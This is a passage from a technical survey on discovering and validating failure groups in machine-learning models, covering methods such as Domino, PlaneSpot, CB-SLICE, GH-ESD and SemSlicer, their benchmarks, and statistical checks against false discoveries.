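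The tool groups the results by strategy, type of failure and product category, and shows unsuccessful attempts alongside successful ones, so a reviewer can see how often each kind of attack works. But the categories are fixed in advance. If the assistant fails mainly when people shop for an elderly relative, those failures will be spread over several categories, and someone has to notice what they share.

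Testers often accepted the marked failures and draft reports with few changes, which is a concern because automatic judgments can be badly wrong. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), software that tested language models with varied prompts identified 312 possible failures, but people confirmed only 19 when they checked. A tester who approved all 312 without reading them would have reported 293 failures that did not exist. That software was different, so its error rate does not carry over to the shopping study.

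## Automatic grouping, measured against known failures

With the tools described so far, a person has to supply the concept, or at least recognise one in an odd prediction. In automatic slice discovery, an algorithm first takes the tested model and a labeled dataset and returns groups of items on which the model does badly. A person then works out what the items in each group share.

Automatic grouping is attractive mainly because nobody has to anticipate the failure. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that even a dataset with detailed tags helps only if its developers foresaw which tags would matter. The algorithm also goes through the whole dataset, while someone using a map checks only the items they open. But it needs the correct label for every item it searches.

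A useful group of errors needs both a high error rate and coherence, meaning that its items fit one description. A random handful of misclassified images has an error rate of 100%, but the images may have nothing in common.

### How Domino forms its groups

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that embeds the items, groups them and then describes each group in words. For photographs, the embeddings come from CLIP. For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity (EEG), the researchers trained similar models on each type of data paired with doctors' reports.

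The grouping step uses a mixture model, which treats the data as if 25 hidden groups had produced them. Each group has a centre and a spread in the embedding space, a mix of true classes and a mix of predicted classes. The algorithm looks for the groups that maximise

$$\ell = \sum_i \log \sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i\mid j)\,P(y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}$$

Here, $P(j)$ is the share of the data in group $j$, $z_i$ is the embedding of item $i$, $y_i$ is its true class and $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction. The algorithm estimates how likely each item is to belong to each group, recalculates the groups' properties from these estimates, and repeats both steps. At the start, nearly all items in a group share the same true class and the same prediction.

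The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the true and predicted classes count compared with the embedding. Suppose a classifier predicts a bird in a photograph of an empty sky. The photograph could belong to either of two equally large groups. The classifier predicts a bird in 90% of the images in each group, but 90% of the images in group A have no bird, compared with 30% in group B. The classes therefore fit A three times better (0.81 against 0.27). Suppose the embedding fits B 100 times better. With $\gamma$ = 1, the photograph is 33 times more likely to belong to B. With $\gamma$ = 10, the value in the experiments, the factor of 3 becomes about 59,000, and the photograph is 590 times more likely to belong to A.

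A high $\gamma$ therefore groups errors of one kind, even if the images look less alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering $\gamma$ to group more similar images when the groups seem incoherent, and raising it when the model does well on the grouped images.

Domino keeps the groups in which the true and predicted classes differ most. In group A, 10% of the images contain a bird, but the classifier predicts a bird in 90% of them, a difference of 80 points. In group B, the difference is 20 points.

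To describe a group, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the result. The subtraction keeps Domino from always picking the class name. Suppose a group of misclassified cats averages (0.8, 0.5), all cats average (0.8, 0.1), and the phrases "cat" and "grass" have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Domino would pick "cat" without the subtraction, by 0.8 to 0.5, but picks "grass" with it, by 0.4 to 0.

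An expert writes templates for the phrases before the search, and somebody has to interpret the results afterward. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the phrases came from the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. The algorithm doesn't use this vocabulary to form groups, so it can still find a group that no phrase fits, but its description of that group will be wrong.

### Clustering on a flat map

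PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' algorithm, uses the tested model's inner representation instead of CLIP. It takes all images of one class, reduces each image's representation to two numbers, and appends a third, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by an adjustable weight. It then clusters these triples with an ordinary mixture model, using a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters.

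Plumb and colleagues reduced the data this far because clustering is generally easier in few dimensions. The reduction may also help the errors stand out, since each item's error is one of only three numbers that PlaneSpot uses for clustering. When Eyuboglu and colleagues added the error to a full embedding, clustering often missed the failure groups, probably because one number had little influence among so many.

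PlaneSpot ranks its clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster with 20 errors among 25 images scores 16 and ranks above one with 60 errors among 300, which scores 12. PlaneSpot doesn't name its clusters, so a person has to look at the images in each one to find the concept.

### Planting a failure and scoring its recovery

Nobody knows all the failure groups of an ordinary model, so nobody can tell how many an algorithm missed. Benchmarks avoid this problem by creating failures on purpose. Eyuboglu and colleagues made a subclass rare, made an irrelevant attribute correlate with the class, or gave some members of a subclass wrong training labels. They kept a case only if the trained model was at least ten percentage points less accurate on the group meant to fail. This left 1,235 cases across photographs, X-rays and EEG recordings.

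A trained model may also fail on groups that nobody planted, and an algorithm that finds one of them gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added cases with simulated predictions, in which errors outside the planted group were random.

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, which generates pictures of simple shapes, and trained a classifier to tell whether a picture contains a square. They mislabeled every training picture in certain groups, such as those with both a square and a circle. Only a few known properties vary between the pictures, so the researchers could check that the classifier had exactly the failures they intended. It was about 99% accurate outside the mislabeled groups and almost always wrong inside them.

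Precision and recall, which Chen and colleagues used to judge anchors, can also score a proposed group. Here, precision is the share of the proposed group that belongs to the planted group, and recall is the share of the planted group that the proposed group covers.

Suppose the planted group is 50 images of snowy stop signs. An algorithm proposes group A with 20 images, 18 of them snowy stop signs. Its precision is 18/20, or 0.9, but its recall is 18/50, or 0.36. Group B has 30 images, 25 of them snowy stop signs that are not in A, so its precision is 0.83. Together, A and B cover 43 of the 50 images, or 86%. Group C has 40 images, 7 of them snowy stop signs, so its precision is 0.18.

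On SpotCheck, Plumb and colleagues count a planted group as found if proposed groups with a precision of at least 0.8 together cover at least 80% of it. A and B pass this test together, because a person who saw both could combine them. The discovery rate is the share of planted groups found. The false discovery rate is the share of proposed groups, such as C, that match no planted group.

Eyuboglu and colleagues use precision-at-10, which is calculated from only the ten images that best fit a proposed group. If nine of A's top ten are snowy stop signs, A scores 0.9, regardless of what else the group contains or how many snowy stop signs it misses. This suits a person who will look at only a few examples, but it doesn't measure how large the failure is.

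### Results from 2022

Domino recovered the planted group in 36% of the 1,235 cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the group's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on how the researchers planted the failure.

Domino did best on rare and mislabeled groups of photographs, with a mean precision-at-10 of 0.64, about twice that of the next best method. On photographs with a planted correlation, it lost to a much simpler method that only sorts images by true and predicted class. If a bird classifier relies on sky, most of its false positives will be skies without birds, so the false positives already form the failure group. Correlations account for 706 of the 1,235 cases, so when one is suspected, it makes sense to check the confusion matrix before running a complex algorithm.

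Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot with Domino and two other methods, Spotlight and Barlow. They tested the methods on 100 SpotCheck classifiers and then on classifiers trained on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs. For COCO, they lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5.

| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
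| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Even with the lower thresholds, every method found far fewer failures in photographs than in pictures of shapes. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on COCO is uncertain, because each figure has a standard error of 0.05. Domino did better when a classifier had a single, broadly defined failure group.

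All the methods found a smaller share of the groups when a classifier had several, and merging two planted groups into one was a common mistake. Most had more trouble with narrowly defined groups, such as elephants with people, than with broader ones, such as zebras. Many were also sensitive to their settings. On SpotCheck, the researchers could tune these settings on 20 classifiers with known failures, but someone with a real model has no such classifiers to tune on.

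A later paper, *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), compares its own method with PlaneSpot on SpotCheck pictures with four varying features. Plumb and colleagues used six to eight, so scores from the two versions of the benchmark are not directly comparable.

### Groups built from named concepts

Domino chooses its descriptions after forming the groups, so a description may be unrelated to why the model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model, which has two parts. The first predicts whether an image shows each concept on a list, such as "medium size" or "lake". The second predicts the class from those predictions alone.

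CB-SLICE starts from the images the model misclassifies. For each concept, it calculates how much the predicted class would change if someone overruled the concept prediction:

$$T = (1-c)\,D(\hat y_{c=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + c\,D(\hat y_{c=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

Here, $c$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, $\hat y$ is the original class prediction, and $\hat y_{c=0}$ and $\hat y_{c=1}$ are the predictions after setting the concept to absent or present. $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The method averages $T$ over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts. It then clusters the errors by their scores on these concepts, favouring clusters whose members share both the true and the predicted concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which items belong to it.

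Because of the weights in $T$, a concept that the model gets wrong with high confidence may miss the top ten, unless less confident errors raise its average. The second part of the model receives only yes or no for each concept, so only switching a concept to the opposite value can change the output, and $T$ weights that change by the probability of the opposite value. Suppose the model wrongly predicts "medium size", and removing that concept would lower the probability of a waterbird from 0.8 to 0.3, which gives $D$ = 0.58. If the model gave "medium size" a probability of 0.6, $T$ is 0.4 × 0.58, or 0.23. If it gave a probability of 0.99, $T$ is only 0.006.

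This approach is useful because it separates failures that need different fixes. In one group, the model misclassified land birds as waterbirds after wrongly predicting the concept "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, so the wrong concept led to the wrong class. A water background alone could not explain these errors, since the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water. To fix such errors, a developer has to improve the concept prediction.

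In other groups, the model predicts every listed concept correctly but still gets the class wrong, usually because that combination of concepts is rare. Konforti and colleagues trained a model to add two handwritten digits from 0 to 3 but gave it few examples of 2 and 2. It recognised both digits but gave the wrong sum. This resembles what Meek calls ignorance, and the remedy is to add examples of the rare combination.

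The researchers tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known failures. The table gives results for jointly trained concept models. The last two columns show how much of the whole proposed group belongs to the known failure group.

| Dataset | Precision-at-10, Domino | Precision-at-10, CB-SLICE | Whole group, Domino | Whole group, CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
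| Blond men and women with heavy makeup | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Cats outdoors and dogs indoors | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Part of this lead comes from CB-SLICE grouping only errors, which Konforti and colleagues suggest is why it does so well. In the bird data, the known failure groups make up 5% of all validation images but, judging from the reported accuracies, about 48% of the errors. Running Domino on the errors alone would be a fairer comparison. A group made only of errors also doesn't show how often the model fails on the concept. If a model gets 90% of zebras with people right, as in an example from Plumb and colleagues, a group containing only the other 10% would make it look as if the model always fails on them.

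Most of the human work comes before the search, when someone has to supply the concept list and label the training data with it. The bird data use 112 labels for parts of the bird and four for the background. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the list must be complete and accurate enough to describe the failures. In all four datasets, the list contained the concepts that define the known failure groups, so the tests don't show what happens when one of those concepts is missing.

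The concept model also has its own failures. It recognised only 38% of cats outdoors, while an ordinary network recognised 68%. Someone who plans to use the ordinary network would have to check whether it also fails on a group found through the concept model.

### Testing statements about single objects

If a model misses one of ten cars in a photograph, labeling the whole photograph an error hides which car it missed. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for failure groups among individual objects, and defines the groups by statements such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

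Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, generates the statements. It lists likely difficulties based on a short description of the task, and also suggests statements based on captions of objects in the dataset. A second model that handles images and text checks each object against each statement. The object's score for each statement is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.75.

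GH-ESD accepts a statement if errors become more common as the score rises. It sorts the objects with scores above 0.5, moves a window along them, fits a line in each window, and requires the steepest slope to exceed 0.2. The statement about dumpsters that look like trucks passed this test, while the one about very distant cars did not show a consistent trend.

Taking the steepest of many slopes makes the test easier to pass by chance. In a window of five objects with scores from 0.90 to 0.94, a single error on the highest-scoring object gives a slope of 20. The researchers also tried a rank correlation that had to be both strong and statistically significant. Its overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope test, so the choice of test mattered little on their data.

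To measure how well automatic grouping recovers known failures, Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark from over 12,000 images. Three experienced researchers studied the pooled errors of five models and defined 42 failure groups. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the groups, about 36 hours per group. The benchmark uses errors that models actually made, so it is more realistic than one with planted failures.

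For locating objects, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags. GH-ESD's general list of difficulties contributed most, reaching 0.62 on its own, compared with 0.21 for the statements based on captions. GH-ESD also gave people much less to read, with 102 statements compared with HiBug2's 3,666 combinations. About 74% of the statements and 36% of the combinations were related to an annotated group. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which proposals were related, and it had also written GH-ESD's statements.

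The researchers also used one statement to repair a model. They retrained it to locate bicycles, giving extra weight to images in which a person partly hid the bicycle. Its average precision rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images. This is useful evidence that the group mattered, but it covers only one group.

With GH-ESD, a person describes the task and reads the accepted statements, but nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. The search still depends on what the language model proposes, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not claim that its list is complete.

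Scores on older benchmarks depend heavily on the setup. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a precision-at-10 of 1.00 for Domino on the bird data, while Konforti and colleagues measured between 0.53 and 0.72. Konforti and colleagues rebuilt the validation set so that the failure groups stayed rare, and had Domino form only four groups, which may explain the gap.

### Asking a person to confirm membership

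GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. A person can see that these errors may belong together, because the model seems to place colder cities further north. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses such judgments to guide the search for groups of errors. A person starts with a few items from a suspected group, an algorithm picks another, and the person decides whether it belongs. The algorithm then retrains a small classifier on the person's decisions and picks again.

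The researchers tested this on online comments from a toxicity dataset, representing each comment by the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024. They used the dataset's existing labels instead of a person's answers. For comments marked "disagree", which are hard to recognise from their words, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 labels. At ten seconds per comment, a person would need about 42 minutes to label 250 comments and almost 35 hours to label the full set.

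Picking the comments whose group membership was most uncertain worked better than picking at random or for variety. This method, uncertainty sampling, is poor at finding confident errors. But here the uncertainty is about whether a comment belongs to a group someone has already noticed, so comments near the group's boundary are worth asking about.

The figure of 85.8% is hard to judge without knowing how common the group is. If 80% of the comments lay outside it, always answering no would be 80% accurate. The figure is also the best test result among several setups, and a user would need more labels to do the careful tuning that setup required. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier and took a few hundred labels. The experiment measures how well the method extends a known group, one concept at a time, once a person has noticed the concept.

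### Failures outside the answer key

Every benchmark here scores an algorithm against groups that people defined beforehand, although the main reason to automate the search is to find failures that nobody anticipated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced all predictions outside their annotated groups with correct ones so that other errors could not affect the scores, but this also removed any unanticipated failures the algorithms might have found. Konforti and colleagues did find groups that matched no known failure, such as 3s that the model classified as 2s, but could judge these groups only by looking at examples.

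Planted failures may also be easier to find than natural ones. A SpotCheck classifier is almost always wrong inside a planted group, while a real classifier's error rates on menus and catering pages might differ by 20 percentage points. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether failures caused by mislabeled training images resemble those that arise naturally. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give people a false sense of security, and recommend continuing to use ordinary, representative test sets.

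High precision doesn't guarantee that a person will understand a group either. The benchmark names one group "snowy stop signs", but a user sees only ten pictures and might decide that the problem is red signs or poor light. An automatic description can mislead them further. For one group of misclassified women, Domino's keywords included "man", and those of another tool, Bias-to-Text, included "native". Plumb and colleagues propose asking people to describe each group they see, then measuring the model's accuracy on new images that fit the description.

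## Whether the groups people name really fail on fresh data

A group of errors can make it look as if a model fails on a concept even when the model does no worse on that concept than on anything else. Several errors can fall in the same group by chance, and a search for errors can leave out the items that the model got right. Plumb and colleagues propose testing the model on new items that fit the group's description, which guards against both problems.

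### How luck and selection produce false groups

Suppose a model gets 5% of items wrong and does equally well on every concept, so it has no failure groups at all. Someone checks 1,000 groups of 20 items each. The chance that a group contains at least four errors is

$$P(X\ge 4)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{20}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{20-k}=0.016$$

About 16 of the groups will therefore have an error rate of 20% or more, at least four times the average. A person who sees only these 16 groups will probably find something that the items in some of them have in common. Testing the groups on fresh data usually shows that the high error rates were due to chance. With 20 new items for each of the 16 groups, there is a 77% chance that none of them reaches four errors again. Larger groups also help, because the chance of an error rate of 20% or more in a group of 100 items is about one in ten million.

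Software that tries combinations of tags can easily check 1,000 groups. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) warns that such tools produce more false discoveries because they keep testing until they find something interesting. Someone moving anchors around a map checks fewer groups but has the same problem, and nobody counts the groups they looked at briefly and dismissed.

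People exploring charts can make many false discoveries. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found that over 60% of the insights people reported were false. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) say in *Odds and insights* that the dataset was synthetic, and they cite another study with more specific tasks where the rate was about 20%. The people in these studies were looking for patterns in tables of data, not for a model's errors, so the rates do not apply to groups of model errors.

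The simplest and safest protection, according to *VizRec* (2018), is to test each finding on a separate sample that played no part in the search. This leaves less data to search, which matters when the concept is rare. Standard corrections for multiple tests assume that the user chose the tests before seeing the data, which someone exploring doesn't do. Zgraggen and colleagues got results similar to those from a separate sample by accounting for every comparison a person had made, including those that led to nothing.

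Selecting images for their errors can create a false group even when chance plays no part, as with the zebras in the previous section, and even if the group includes some correct predictions. Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of stop signs in snow, and the model misses 50 of them, the same 10% that it misses among all stop signs. An algorithm that looks for errors returns 20 of the snowy signs, 15 of which the model missed. Every image fits the description and the group's error rate is 75%, but snow doesn't affect how often the model misses stop signs. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) suspect in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* that automatic tools often create such groups, because their designers built them to return groups with many errors. A person who opens only the odd-coloured marks near an anchor could make the same mistake.

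### Measuring the performance gap

Johnson and colleagues call a person's description of a group a hypothesis and judge it by the performance gap. This is the model's average accuracy minus its accuracy on all items that fit the description:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(f,\Phi)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]\;-\;\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\Phi}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

$f$ is the model, $D$ is the set of all images containing a certain object, and $\Phi$ is the subset that fits the description. The term $\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$ is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. A hypothesis counts as correct if the gap is larger than a threshold $\tau$, which Johnson and colleagues set at 0.2, or 20 percentage points. In the stop sign example, both accuracies are 90%, so the gap is 0 and the hypothesis is wrong. If the model found only 60% of the snowy signs, the gap would be 30 points.

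There is usually no list of all the images that fit a group's description, so the model's accuracy on the group has to be estimated from a sample. Small samples make this estimate unreliable. Suppose the model's accuracy is 85% on all images of an object and 75% on the group, a true gap of 10 points. With 15 images from the group, the measured gap will exceed 20 points about 15% of the time. With 40 images, this happens about 5% of the time.

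### Testing 180 hypotheses

Johnson and colleagues used this measure to test whether Domino and PlaneSpot, the two automatic grouping algorithms from the previous section, lead people to correct hypotheses. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on COCO photographs without planting any failures. They chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and took four groups per object from each algorithm. For comparison, they made four more groups per object from randomly chosen misclassified images, for a total of 60 groups.

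The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision, or had worked in a related field. Each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them, and three participants saw each group. A group appeared as a grid of 20 images with the model's errors marked. For each group, the participant described a single concept on which the model might do badly, selected the images that fit, and rated how hard the group was to describe.

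To test each of the 180 resulting hypotheses, the researchers used CLIP to rank the images of the object by similarity to the description. They looked through the 80 closest and kept up to 40 that fit, without seeing the model's predictions or which method had produced the group. They found at least 15 fitting images for 136 hypotheses and left out the other 44, so the study covers the rarest concepts least well.

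The researchers also had to correct for a bias in CLIP, which seems to rank clear, typical views higher, and these are easier for a model to recognise. The model recognised 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli" but only 58% of all broccoli images. In the main analysis, the researchers therefore compared each group with the 100 images closest to the object's name. They repeated the analysis twice, once comparing each group with the whole class and once using a contrastive search, which looks for images that fit the description better than they fit the object's name alone.

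| Source of the groups | Images fitting the description, of 20 | Correct, main analysis | Correct, compared with whole class | Correct, contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |

In the main analysis, only Domino did significantly better than random errors. Its advantage was significant at every threshold from 10 to 40 points, while PlaneSpot's was significant only at 30. The difference between Domino and PlaneSpot narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). These tests treat the hypotheses as independent, but three people described each group and each person described 12 groups, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest.

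The order of the three methods is more trustworthy than the percentages, which depend on how the images are found. In a small trial with five descriptions, the model recognised 47% of the images that matched the descriptions in the ordinary search, but 30% of those in the contrastive search. This 17-point gap is nearly as large as the threshold, even though the descriptions were the same.

The images were also not entirely fresh, since they apparently came from the same test set that the algorithms had searched. Johnson and colleagues do not mention removing the 20 images that participants had already seen. Any overlap would make hypotheses look more correct than they are, because those images contain many errors. Even so, about half of PlaneSpot's hypotheses and a quarter of Domino's failed the main test.

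Even when people looked at random errors, about a third of their hypotheses were correct. Real failure groups contain a disproportionate share of the errors, so they appear fairly often in a random selection. Domino roughly doubles the success rate, but a team using Domino would still waste some work if it acted on every group it named.

### Coherence did not predict correctness

Earlier evaluations often treated a group as useful if most of its items fit one description. Johnson and colleagues tested this assumption on the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. The number of images that fit the description had a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the gap and 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct, and neither correlation was significant. When at least 15 of the 20 images fit the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

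PlaneSpot's groups were as coherent as Domino's, and participants found them about as easy to describe, but fewer of the participants' hypotheses about them were correct.

With about 85 hypotheses, the study can rule out a strong link between coherence and correctness, but not a weak one, such as a true correlation of 0.2. Each verdict also rests on a small sample, which adds noise and pushes any measured correlation towards zero. But coherence could substitute for testing only if the link were strong, and the results are evidence against that.

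This matters for concept maps because they make it easy to find coherent groups. An anchor gathers items that share its concept, whether or not the model fails on them.

Some later evaluations still rely on users' impressions. In the user study for *HiBug2* (2025), four machine learning practitioners compared its groups with those of an older version, and all four preferred the new version for coherence, coverage, usefulness and overall experience. The researchers did not ask them to write hypotheses that could be tested on new images.

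### Different people named different groups

All three viewers gave the same description for only 25% of the 40 groups that Domino and PlaneSpot produced, such as a PlaneSpot group they all described as "broccoli on pizza". For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed.

Two annotators marked which pairs of descriptions meant the same thing. Johnson and colleagues counted a pair as synonymous if either annotator marked it. Only one annotator had marked 22 of the 48 pairs counted this way, so requiring both would have shown even less agreement among the descriptions.

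The instructions probably caused some of the disagreement. In a pilot study, participants could describe a group freely and often named two concepts, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes beside a striped animal. The main study allowed only one concept, so two people who saw the same two could each pick a different one. Different descriptions can also both be correct, or overlap heavily, like "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children".

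One person's name for a group is therefore only one possible reading of it. Johnson and colleagues suggest having a team discuss several descriptions. The team can then test each one the same way, and the description with the largest gap is a better guide to what the model gets wrong than the one that sounds most natural. When several descriptions are tested, one may come out ahead by luck, so the description with the largest gap needs to be tested again on another fresh sample.

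Precise wording also helps with the test. Two people might disagree about which images show "stop signs far away from the camera", and the measured gap would depend on which images they included. Johnson and colleagues had to write a guide for deciding which images fit each description. For example, an image could count as "people feeding a giraffe" only if it showed at least one person and either the person or the giraffe was holding food.

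### AdaVision and Domino on new images

Gao and colleagues ran a similar test to compare Domino with AdaVision, their tool for searching a large image collection by description. They used six ImageNet categories: bananas, brooms, candles, lemons, sandals and wine bottles. They took five descriptions per category from each method. For every usable description, they retrieved images from LAION-5B, took the first 50 that fit, and counted how often the model predicted an object that wasn't in the picture. They left out images that AdaVision users had already seen.

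One version of Domino generated descriptions by filling in templates such as "a photo of [word] and banana", and the other used a captioning model, OFA. About 62% of the template descriptions and 33% of the captions were nonsensical or did not mention the right object. One read "a photo of setup by banana". Gao and colleagues excluded such descriptions from the failure rates.

| Images | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
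|---|---|---|
| Generic description ("a photo of" the object) | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, template descriptions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

AdaVision's average gap relative to the generic images was 27 points for ViT-H/14 and 41 for ResNet-50. Domino's was 6 or 7 points for ViT-H/14 and between 5 and 10 for ResNet-50. AdaVision's gap was large for ResNet-50 even though its users had tested only ViT-H/14, so their descriptions seem to capture images that are hard for several models. Domino, by contrast, had searched for each model's errors separately.

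One of Domino's captions was "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". It makes sense and describes a real photograph, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that fit it. The caption did not describe whatever caused the original failures. An AdaVision user would have seen the model succeed on most such images and could have changed the description.

The comparison favoured AdaVision in several ways. Gao and colleagues chose the five AdaVision topics with the most failures in each category. One of the researchers ran the sessions for candles and wine bottles, and presumably knew the tool far better than an ordinary user. AdaVision had up to 20 minutes of human work per category, while nobody looked at Domino's groups to improve the descriptions. The template version's rate for ViT-H/14 is based on only about 11 descriptions, because the rest were unusable or matched no images.

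The test images also came from LAION-5B, the pool that AdaVision users had searched, which may favor AdaVision. Excluding the images they had seen does not fully fix this, because the users had shaped their descriptions around what LAION-5B returns for them. As a partial check, the repair experiment also tested images from a Google search. Before the repair, ViT-H/14's failure rate on the AdaVision topics was only about four percentage points lower on those images than on new ones from LAION-5B. The choice of pool therefore explains only a small part of AdaVision's lead.

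### Why the verdicts on Domino differ

Johnson and colleagues found Domino useful, but Gao and colleagues found that models did little worse on its groups than on ordinary images. The two studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the disagreement.

One difference is the strength of the tested model. Johnson's ResNet-18 missed between 17% and 42% of the images of each object, so Domino had many errors to group. ViT-H/14 made far fewer errors. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per category, so at the reported failure rate of 11.5%, Domino had to form its five groups from about six errors per category. Its usual settings produced groups without any errors, so Gao and colleagues raised the weight on errors from 10 to 40. At that weight, a group may be little more than a few unrelated errors and images that resemble them.

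The descriptions also came from different sources. Johnson's participants looked at 20 images and could ignore those that didn't fit, whereas Gao's software chose a phrase without understanding why the images belonged together. The results for ResNet-50 suggest that the source matters. ResNet-50 failed on 24% of the ImageNet images, within the range of Johnson's model, yet Domino's automatic descriptions led to gaps of only 5 to 10 points. However, Johnson and colleagues also gave Domino a larger test set, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

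The third difference is that Johnson and colleagues counted hypotheses with a gap above 20 points, while Gao and colleagues averaged failure rates. A fixed threshold in points is much harder to reach when the model is strong. In Johnson's broccoli sample, the model missed 12%, so a group passed if the model missed more than 32% of it, which is less than three times the sample's rate. ViT-H/14 failed on 1.3% of generic images, so a group would need a failure rate above 21%, or 16 times as high. A group on which ViT-H/14 failed five times as often as usual would not count, although a developer might well want to know about it.

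No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Having people describe Domino's groups for ViT-H/14 would show how much the automatic descriptions contributed to the poor results. For now, Domino looks most useful when the model still makes many errors, a person reads and describes the groups, and the test set is large enough to check those descriptions.

### Showing people counter-examples

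Some of Johnson's participants wanted to see more than 20 images so they could check their descriptions. The researchers propose letting users test hypotheses as they go, particularly by showing them examples that contradict the hypothesis. If a user thinks the model fails on snowy stop signs, these would be snowy stop signs it recognised. Most tools retrieve the items most similar to those that already support the user's idea, which could strengthen a false belief.

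Johnson and colleagues did not test this proposal, and neither did the later studies. The closest is *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), in which people tried to work out what triggers a fault in an agent that learns by trial and error. Some used a tool called ASQ-IT to request videos of the agent in situations they specified. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first hypothesis after watching the videos, and four of those six improved their answers. Only one person using the comparison tool, HIGHLIGHTS, revised a hypothesis. This suggests that people change their minds when they can look for evidence themselves. But the study had very few participants, the task did not involve groups of data, and ASQ-IT users chose which videos to request, so they could still have looked only for evidence that supported their hypothesis.

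An earlier study, *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), let people test their hypotheses on additional examples. All the participants found this useful, although three were unsure how specific to make a hypothesis. Participants' opinions are weaker evidence that such testing helps than a measured increase in correct conclusions would be.

Another approach is to find every item that fits the description, including those the model gets right. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, built SemSlicer to do this. The user names a concept, such as "Muslim" for a toxicity classifier that may wrongly flag comments about Muslims. GPT-4 labels a few examples, and a smaller language model uses them to decide whether each item in the dataset fits the concept. Apart from labelling mistakes, the group therefore contains successes and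 failures in their natural proportions. Labelling 6,000 comments took about 14 minutes and cost $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members were already known. The tested models did significantly worse than average on seven of these groups. When SemSlicer picked the members instead, the results still identified all seven, with one false positive. This worked even where SemSlicer was poor at picking members, as with comments about women, where its F1 score was only 42.5%.

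The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because both sets of groups came from the same data. If a model did badly on a group by chance, it would probably also do badly on SemSlicer's version of that group, and the result would count as a success. With 26 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant difference. Statistical significance is also easier to reach than Johnson's 20 points. One of the seven groups had an accuracy of 87.3%, which is 6.2 points below the average of 93.5%.

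Seeing all the matches can also reveal a problem with the description. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "he" or "she". The researcher then realised they were really interested in imbalances of power, and a second search produced groups that fit much better. This was a single case, but it shows why someone should read some of the fresh items before trusting the error rate.

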